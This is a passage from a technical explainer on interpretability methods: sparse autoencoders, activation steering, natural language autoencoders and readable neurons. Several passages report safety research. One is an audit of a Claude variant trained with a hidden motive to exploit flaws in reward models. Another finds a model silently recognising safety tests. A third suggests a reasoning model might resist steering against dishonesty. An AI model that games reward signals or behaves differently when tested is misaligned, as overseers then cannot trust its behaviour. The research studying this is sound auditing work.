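With one concept present, the interference disappears. With two, the readings pick out the right concepts but at half their true strength. With three, the arrows cancel, leaving nothing to read. Other reading weights would not help much, because the arrows add up to zero, so no single layer of weights followed by a ReLU gets all the single and paired cases exactly right.

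Language seems to suit this arrangement, since any given sentence is about very few of the things a model knows. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

x = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ

where x is the list of activations, there are many more directions fⱼ than numbers in x, and almost all of the strengths aⱼ are zero for any one token. How far real models fit this formula is an open question. When Goodfire released its first SAE in September 2024, it called the picture "still largely an intuition", with limited evidence outside toy models.

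### Training the second network

Researchers can record x, but they know neither the directions nor the strengths. An SAE has to learn both. In the version set out in Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, it does so in two steps:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, turns the activations into a much longer list h with one number for each feature. Korznikov and colleagues used lists 32 times as long as x. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds everything up to give a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

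L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β Σⱼ |hⱼ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. Minimizing it alone would be of little use, because with so many features there are endless ways to rebuild x, most of them meaningless mixtures. The second term penalizes feature activity, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time, but on its own it would switch all of them off. The researcher sets the balance between the two terms with β.

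The sparsity penalty has side effects. For a single feature whose true strength is 1 and whose direction the SAE has already learned, the loss is (1 − h)² + βh. This is lowest at h = 1 − β/2, so the SAE always slightly underestimates the feature's strength. The penalty is also the same for two copies of a feature at half strength as for one at full strength, and Goodfire found repeated "echo" features that fired on similar text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest numbers in h, setting the rest to zero. This variant, TopK, fixes the number of active features directly.

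Many features also die during training, meaning they stop activating on any text. Only 12 million of the 34 million features in one Anthropic SAE were live. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4 by using better starting weights and an extra training term that reactivated dead features.

### From stored activations to steering

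For its first SAE, Goodfire ran a dataset of real chatbot conversations through Llama 3 8B and saved the residual stream at layer 19 for every token. It shuffled the saved activations before training, because neighbouring tokens come from the same text. SAEs trained on web pages instead of conversations found interesting features that transferred poorly to chat, probably because many of the features that control a chatbot's style fire on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

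The features of a trained SAE come without labels. To label a feature, Goodfire showed Claude samples of text that activated it, weakly as well as strongly, and asked what they had in common. Goodfire then checked the label by having a language model use it to tell text that activated the feature from text that did not. In a harder test, the language model had to find the one real example among three distractors from features with similar labels. The labels were weakest for some of the most influential features. These often fired on punctuation or special tokens, and Claude tended to describe the token instead of the information about the conversation that the model being studied had stored there.

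The last stage is steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. The reconstruction is never perfect, so Goodfire keeps the error, ε = x − x̂, and adds it back after editing h. The algebra then becomes very simple. If the user changes feature j from hⱼ to hⱼ′, the new activations are

x_new = x + (hⱼ′ − hⱼ) dⱼ

where dⱼ is the feature's direction. Steering with an SAE therefore amounts to adding a multiple of one direction to the residual stream, and the SAE's contribution is to suggest which direction.

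Some of the suggested features steered the model reliably, while others that looked almost the same had little or no effect, so a good label did not guarantee any influence on the output. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, but suppressing it often took several. Goodfire suspected that later layers could restore a suppressed feature.

Training an SAE requires activations, and collecting them from a very large model is a separate engineering job. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026, describes how the company did it for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. A useful SAE for a smaller model takes tens of millions of tokens, but Goodfire wanted 3 billion for Kimi, about half the length of English Wikipedia. The compressed activations from a single layer filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.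 At 100 tokens a second, collecting them would have taken nearly a year.

Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models quickly. It fed in finished text, so the model could process many tokens in parallel instead of writing them one at a time. But SGLang gets its speed by joining unrelated texts into one batch and cutting long texts into chunks, so Goodfire had to record which token each activation came from and sort the activations afterwards. The model also ran on eight graphics processors (GPUs), each holding a slice of the weights. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after the processors had combined their partial results, so it didn't have to assemble them itself.

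The remaining difficulty was moving the data without stalling the model. The program first made a fast copy within GPU memory, and separate processes then moved it to ordinary memory and to disk. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten machines finished in about six hours. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. Goodfire trained an SAE on the data and demonstrated steering Kimi's written reasoning as the model produced it.

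### Steering Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1

Goodfire released its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024 through Ember, an API that lets outside programs use the model and its features. In January 2025, Goodfire made the SAEs behind Ember free to download, as described in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. According to Goodfire, the 70B model's SAE reads layer 50 of 80 and has about 121 features active at a time. Groups of related features covered biomedical knowledge, programming, physics and the sounds of words.

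In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) demonstrated steering by asking the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, the model used a few pirate expressions, and at about 0.5 its style changed completely. Its accuracy fell more gradually. At 0.6 it got only the galaxy's size wrong. At 1 it got many facts wrong and gave measurements in knots, and at 1.4 every factual claim was false.

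Claude was asked to score the answers for coherence and pirate style, not accuracy, and still gave the last one a high mark. McGrath and colleagues pointed this out, and did not know why steering damaged the model's recall. Anyone who wants pirate talk can ask for it in the prompt, so a steering product has to offer something that prompting cannot. Unexplained damage to unrelated knowledge is a serious drawback for such a product.

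They also found that steering worked best with SAEs that had fewer features and fewer active at once, while recognising concepts in text probably required more features, so one SAE may not suit both uses. They removed features they considered harmful, mostly graphic descriptions of crime picked up from the chat data. Harmful and dead features together made up about 30% of the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% of the larger one.

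DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before answering, was harder to steer. In 2025 Goodfire published two SAEs for it, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Most researchers cannot run a model of that size, so Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* also provides databases of the text that activates each feature most strongly. Some features corresponded to steps in reasoning, such as backtracking from a failed approach.

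According to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, steering R1 from the first token of its reasoning failed, and steering worked only after the model had produced an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggested that the model processes this opening as if it were still part of the prompt.

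Goodfire also found that when it pushed some features too far, R1 first went back to its original behaviour, and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Most models instead become fixated on the concept and then incoherent. Goodfire proposed that training on reasoning had taught R1 to detect confusion in its own activations and correct course, but had not investigated this systematically. If the explanation is right, a reasoning model might also counteract an attempt to suppress dishonesty.

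### What the features leave out

Because steering adds the error back, it can work well even if the SAE has missed most of what the model is doing. To measure how much is missing, researchers run the model on the reconstruction x̂ alone and see how much its loss at predicting text increases. They usually compare this with the increase from setting the activations to zero. OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, meaning that its reconstruction caused 1.8% of the increase that zeroing did.

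Gao and colleagues considered that figure misleading because setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They instead compared GPT-4 with the SAE in place to models trained with less compute, and found that it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Larger SAEs made smaller errors, but the best fit to the trend included a minimum error, which suggests that adding features would not remove the error entirely.

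In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAE features could be useful even if they described activations incompletely. The task was to detect prompts asking for help with something harmful. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Using activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, the team compared a linear probe with probes that could use only a few SAE features. They expected the linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and hoped that probes using a few meaningful features would work better on new kinds of prompt.

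To test this, they held back some jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals, and used different datasets for the final test. They also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. They measured the chance that a probe would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe reached 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

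Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also lost 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the reconstruction left out relevant information. Smith and colleagues could not say whether the SAEs had failed to learn the right concepts or whether "harmful intent" is not a combination of a few of them. They noted that other groups had similarly disappointing results in steering models and removing knowledge from them, and they moved their own effort elsewhere. This was awkward for a company selling SAE-based tools, because the older, cheaper method had done better on a task that customers care about.

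Researchers have also criticised the scores used to judge SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) borrowed the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to saliency maps. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Labels for features from the random copies matched the features' activity about as well as labels for features from the trained models did, especially in the larger models.

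An SAE can find a readable feature for a single word even in a random network, because the network still passes on which word it received. When Heap and colleagues removed that information by giving each word a new random code every time it occurred, the labels did little better than chance. They also found a difference between trained and random models that the usual scores miss. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one word or a few.

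Korznikov and colleagues tested four popular kinds of SAE on artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers made by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When every direction was equally common, three of the four accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in the data, yet one of these three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, although all four accounted for 71% of the variation. The SAEs had learned the common directions and missed the rare ones, which is unfortunate for safety work, where the concept of interest might be very rare.

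They then turned to real models and held parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. These versions scored almost as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels fitted, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. But one version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any target, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The experiments do show that high scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

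The best reply is that an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without being told what to look for, whereas a researcher training a probe must already suspect a concept and have labelled examples of it. In their own experiment, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before comparing the methods, so the winning linear probe owed some of its success to the SAEs.

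Even this advantage is disputed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods, such as looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest, were about as good at exposing flaws in datasets. Goodfire's claims for SAEs were also fairly modest by then. In its work on R1, it called them a central part of the toolbox but said they did not solve the overall problem.

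### Concepts with more than one dimension

If some of the error can't be removed, the cause may be the assumption that each concept is a straight line. Goodfire retired its original SAE demonstration and API in February 2026, then pursued this idea in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026). The series argues that models often store related concepts on manifolds, which are curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional equivalents. The days of the week, for example, form a circle in the activations.

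The shape matters for steering. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle and we want to move the model from Monday to Thursday. The two are about 154 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22% as far from the centre as the days themselves. An activation there corresponds to no day, so the model may respond unpredictably. Moving around the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Goodfire reports that steering along the curve changed behaviour more cleanly than steering along a straight line.

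An SAE can still represent a curve by splitting it into pieces. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* tested SAEs on artificial data and found that how they did this depended on how many features they could use at once. The results ranged from features that each covered a small spot on the shape to a few shared features that acted as coordinates for the whole shape. In real models the researchers found something in between, with features covering overlapping regions of different sizes. In Llama 3.1 8B, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fired at one end of a curve for temperature, and another for extreme heat fired at the other end. Both labels were accurate, but neither showed that the model had arranged temperatures in order.

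Goodfire recovered such shapes by grouping features whose activity was statistically related and examining each group together. This gives old SAEs a new use. The spread of a concept over many features may also explain some of the disappointing results, since it would make the concept hard to detect or suppress with a single feature. Nobody has shown that this is why the SAE probes did worse in Google DeepMind's comparison.

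In mid-2026 Goodfire introduced a replacement for SAEs called block-sparse featurizers, which Fel, Kowal and Byun describe in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. These networks group directions into blocks of, say, 16 and keep a few whole blocks active instead of a few single directions, so a concept can take up a plane or a larger space. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, moving around inside one block produced pretzels with different twists and braids, whereas adjusting an ordinary SAE feature would only make the image more or less pretzel-like.

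The evidence includes a possible explanation for an old puzzle in the image network InceptionV1. Researchers had known since 2020 that some of its curve-detecting neurons respond to the same curve again when it is turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues found a single block that tracked a curve's angle smoothly. Part of the block repeated every 180 degrees, and the neurons appeared to respond to that part. Across 32,000 concepts in another vision model, DINOv3, the average concept used between two and four dimensions.

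That last figure may depend on the method, because a network designed to find blocks could group separate one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. Blocks also recovered known shapes from artificial data better than SAEs did, but Goodfire had built that data out of manifolds, which favoured the method designed to find them. The results so far are for images, and Fel and colleagues do not expect blocks to be right for every kind of model. Other researchers at Goodfire have questioned whether the field understood superposition correctly.

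### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic, one of Goodfire's investors, took a different route. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept the idea of compressing activations and rebuilding them, but replaced the list of features with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives the activations for a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training minimises the average of

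‖x − R(z)‖²

where z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and in early experiments the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers so first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, after which the pair accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. To check whether the explanations carried information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled them or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

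They also tested whether what the explanations described affected the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line mentioned a carrot, and by the end of that line the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model along the difference between the two results. About half the time, the couplet ended with the new rhyme.

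The NLA also helped researchers find a fault in training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

Anthropic also ran a more formal test, using a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The variant exploited supposed flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that these systems gave such recipes higher scores. An AI auditor had to discover this motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access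 to the training data, and under 3% without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive that connected this quirk to the others.

A tool that fails at least 85% of the time is still far from dependable for audits. The NLA also had an advantage because the researchers built it from the model with the hidden motive, whose weights already contained the relevant knowledge. The choice of layer mattered too, since NLAs that read a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the motive. Still, auditors of a real model could build their NLA the same way, and the SAEs were trained on the same generic data and the same layer.

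Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. In a test of destructive coding, the explanations suggested that the model recognised the test in 16% of cases, though it never wrote that it had. The figure was 26% for a popular set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations. These percentages are useful mainly for comparison, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any one of 50 sampled tokens produced an explanation suggesting recognition, and sampling more tokens would have raised the numbers. But the rate moved in the expected direction when they made the tests more realistic or steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested.

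The verbalizer's main weakness is that some of its output is invented. Its explanations have included quotations and historical records that were not in the prompt. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. Readers can check a quotation against the prompt, but they can't check a statement about what the model was inferring in the same way, and the verbalizer, itself a large language model, might add its own inferences. An SAE is a much simpler calculation with less room for invention, though a language model usually writes its labels too.

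NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for one on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and the finished NLA writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An SAE or a probe can run on far more text, so a developer might use one to search for suspicious passages and run the NLA only on the few that need explaining.

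## Whether a model's own neurons can be read directly

Sparse autoencoders, block-sparse featurizers and natural language autoencoders all require researchers to train a second network before they can study the first. Researchers could skip that step if they could read a model's own neurons, but for several years most of the field thought those neurons couldn't be read directly. In an early paper on sparse autoencoders, Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural unit of computation in a network, but not "a natural unit for human understanding".

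In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence, some of which he helped produce while at OpenAI. By "clean," he means that the things a neuron responds to belong together for reasons a person can find, even if the neuron has more than one job. Cammarata argues that researchers can therefore study the network itself instead of untangling it first.

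### Two famous examples, read again

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in the image network InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers used to study such neurons with feature visualization, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to raise the neuron's activation. Cammarata now distrusts many of the resulting pictures. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press summary of the essay, explains that InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, and that the program tended to add whiskers and fur whatever the neuron responded to.

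Cammarata restricted the search to images that activate the network much as real photographs do, and also looked for images that suppress neuron 4e:55. The results suggest that the neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

That is a better account than "cats and cars", because nobody would have predicted flames from the old label. But it is rather loose, since a description that covers foxes, flames and car bonnets will also fit many other photographs. People can also find plausible themes even in arbitrary directions, as happened with BERT. The description would be more convincing if someone who had never seen the images that activate the neuron most strongly could use it to predict the neuron's response to new ones.

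The other example comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. They had found a car detector whose output seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was short of neurons and was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, which later neurons could read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that pattern. According to Leiphone, AI agents traced the circuit with gradients and ablations and concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to any object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Both the car circuit and the dog circuit use that information later in the network.

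*Zoom In* gave no other example of superposition in a circuit, and Cammarata knows of none published since. That is surprisingly little evidence for an idea that redirected most of a field. Still, two corrected examples do not refute superposition in general. Representing three concepts with two numbers is mathematically possible whatever InceptionV1 does, so the question is how much real networks rely on superposition.

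### Retraining InceptionV1

Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata attributes this to the network's old design, which crowded too much into the later layers. To test this explanation, Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that engineers have adopted since InceptionV1 to help deep layers learn. Cammarata judges 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version to be easy to interpret.

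Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts. One neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars. If networks normally responded to a shortage of neurons with superposition, the small ones should have had neurons that mixed cars with unrelated things.

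According to Leiphone, the most severe version of this test cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the bottleneck. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One detected curves and loops, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected various kinds of circles.

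An early layer is probably a favourable place to run this test, because curves are common in photographs. Sharing neurons between concepts is more useful when the concepts are rare, such as individual people or places, so testing those would tell us more.

The retrained network is also a different network from the one that puzzled people, so its readability does not make the original readable. The result is still encouraging for model designers, because the readability came without extra neurons or new data. Cammarata's evidence for the original design is less impressive. That design still had messy deep layers when it was retrained without the improvements. Cammarata traced how its least readable neurons had developed and found that they had spread during training into reasonable, neighbouring concepts.

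### How a neuron acquires a second job

Cammarata calls this spreading "recursive generalization". A neuron begins to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model at first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only in its final form would call it polysemantic, because the letters and the phrase have no obvious connection.

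This idea risks explaining too much, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. Leiphone gives the example of an image neuron that responds first to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli.

But the offshoot idea predicts something about training that superposition does not. If neurons grow by offshoots, each new response should start from one the neuron already has, so "diy" should come after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Under superposition, a network puts unrelated concepts together merely because they don't interfere, so a new one can join a neuron at any time. Anyone with copies of the model saved during training can check the order in which responses appear. Cammarata reports that the offshoot pattern held everywhere it was possible to look, though a count over randomly chosen neurons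 would be stronger evidence than examples.

Knowing how a neuron came to respond to a mixture of features does not separate those features. Someone who used the trained neuron to find mentions of do-it-yourself projects would still get false alarms from words containing "iy".

### The two poles of a language-model neuron

The neurons in Llama, Qwen and many other recent language models have an extra part, which the simplified formula near the start of this account of transformers left out. They are called SwiGLU neurons. Neuron i reads the residual stream x with two lists of weights, a gate gᵢ and an "up" list uᵢ:

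aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

Neuron i then adds aᵢ wᵢ to the residual stream, where wᵢ is a fixed output vector. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

Suppose the gate gives 3, so SiLU returns about 2.86. If the up part gives 2, the activation is 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector; if the up part gives −2, the neuron subtracts the same amount. With the gate at −3 instead, SiLU returns −0.14, and the activation has a size of only about 0.3 for either value of the up part. So the gate mostly determines whether the neuron has much effect, and the up part determines the sign.

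A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. Different texts usually activate the two poles, so Cammarata describes them separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

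Counting by pole makes the result look somewhat simpler than counting by neuron would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and each of those neurons would still have two jobs in total. Counting by pole is still reasonable because later layers can distinguish the poles by sign, but the result doesn't show that 90% of neurons do one thing.

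Cammarata explains in a footnote that the percentages also depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for the Titanic fires strongly on text about that ship and weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people close to him. If the auditor counts these weak activations, each neuron responds to several things instead of one. The auditor must also decide what counts as one thing, for example whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two.

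The auditing tool also made the opposite mistake. Some of the Titanic neuron's supposedly unrelated functions were the same one, predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it classified each activation using only the text before it. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

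These figures are much higher than those from 2023, when Anthropic's researchers gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability. That year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since, and the percentages alone don't show how much of the rise is due to each. Cammarata considers the exact score unimportant, and kept it only because early readers felt lost without a number.

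### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives firmer evidence. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers, who include Cammarata and McGrath, asked whether neurons are sparse, whether they serve only a few functions, and whether a short description can predict what they do.

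To measure sparsity, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every pass through the model. This raised the model's loss at predicting text by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for instance, would become 2.058, and the typical probability the model gives the correct next token would drop from 13.5% to 12.8%.

The comparison with the intact model shows that, on average, a small share of the activations accounts for most of the model's performance on any one token. This does not mean that an engineer could delete 92% of the neurons, because the strongest ones differ from token to token. The comparison also does not show that the remaining neurons are readable, and an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a few tokens. Small differences in loss can matter more than they seem to, as Gao and colleagues found when they converted GPT-4's losses into training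 compute.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model drove each neuron and which later parts used its output. They grouped these connections into modes, each representing one computational function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that had a much larger effect on the output than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This definition is looser than the old one, because a neuron that fires on two different subjects but does the same thing with both has only one mode. It is also arguably closer to what a mechanistic explanation should describe.

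AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. A description of the Colorado neuron would pass this test easily, since few random passages mention Colorado. The result rules out empty or wrong descriptions, but it does not show that the descriptions are precise. To test precision, the judge would have to distinguish Colorado from Utah, or Denver from Salt Lake City. Goodfire had used a harder test of this sort on its first SAE, taking distractors from features with similar labels.

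A judge that is highly accurate in such a test can also raise many false alarms in use. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among a thousand passages, the judge would have a 95% chance of catching the one real case and would wrongly flag about 50 others.

The simulation test is harder for a description to pass. A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these guesses. They then measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron the guesses undid, as a share of the most that any such replacement could undo. Where the neuron was strongly active, that share was 73%. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and a replacement could undo at most 0.008 of that, the guesses would have undone about 0.0058.

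Because this test changes the model's computation, it shows that the description captures much of what later layers use, which a matching label alone would not show. It is weaker evidence about a whole network of described neurons, because replacing thousands of neurons at once would feed errors from each layer into the next, where they might cancel or accumulate.

In the last test, agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens did. This works only if the description identifies something the neuron responds to. But an agent could succeed with a description of only one mode, so the test is a poor measure of whether a description is complete.

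All of these results are best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that the researchers' descriptions were most precise in those ranges. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Other researchers returned to neurons before Goodfire did. Nine months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAE features do. They used gradients to trace circuits directly on neurons, with no second network.

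### What a neuron writes

Most older research described a neuron by the text that activates it. In the SwiGLU formula, a neuron can only add or subtract its one output vector, which suggests studying its output too. The neuron cannot promote "cat" on one occasion and "car" on another unless the two lie in opposite directions along that vector.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, during a fellowship at Anthropic. One of their neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B, is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires never mentions what the two have in common. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. It does this with negative activations, so a researcher who studied only positive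 activations would have missed it.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers a common worry that each layer might use its own code, which would force researchers to build a new dictionary for every layer.

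Their results on facts were less tidy, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still tell from them how the model recalled it.

The low rate of mixing applies only to neurons' outputs. Someone who sees the "John" neuron fire knows that the model is preparing to output "John", but not whether the subject is the Bible or hacking. Other neurons and attention heads must determine the subject, and an explanation of the model's answer would have to include them.

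### More neurons in larger models

When Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they did not ablate any of its shared expert, which runs for every token alongside the experts that the router picks. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that they had therefore kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. When all the active neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, which is still sparse but less strikingly so.

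The same researchers applied this 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the larger models have so many more of them.

| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
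|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model produced a single token would take almost three million words, at ten words per neuron. Researchers would rarely want all of it, since a circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller than the set of neurons that preserves every prediction. But they still have to find that circuit, and the search grows with the size of the model.

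They also found that neurons in experts look unusually selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. They had not repeated this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the objection may not apply there. They had not yet tested the 90% figure either, but planned to in a separate study.

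### Whether readable neurons make an understood network

*Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". But Altman was not a detached reader, since he took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire about a possible deal, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

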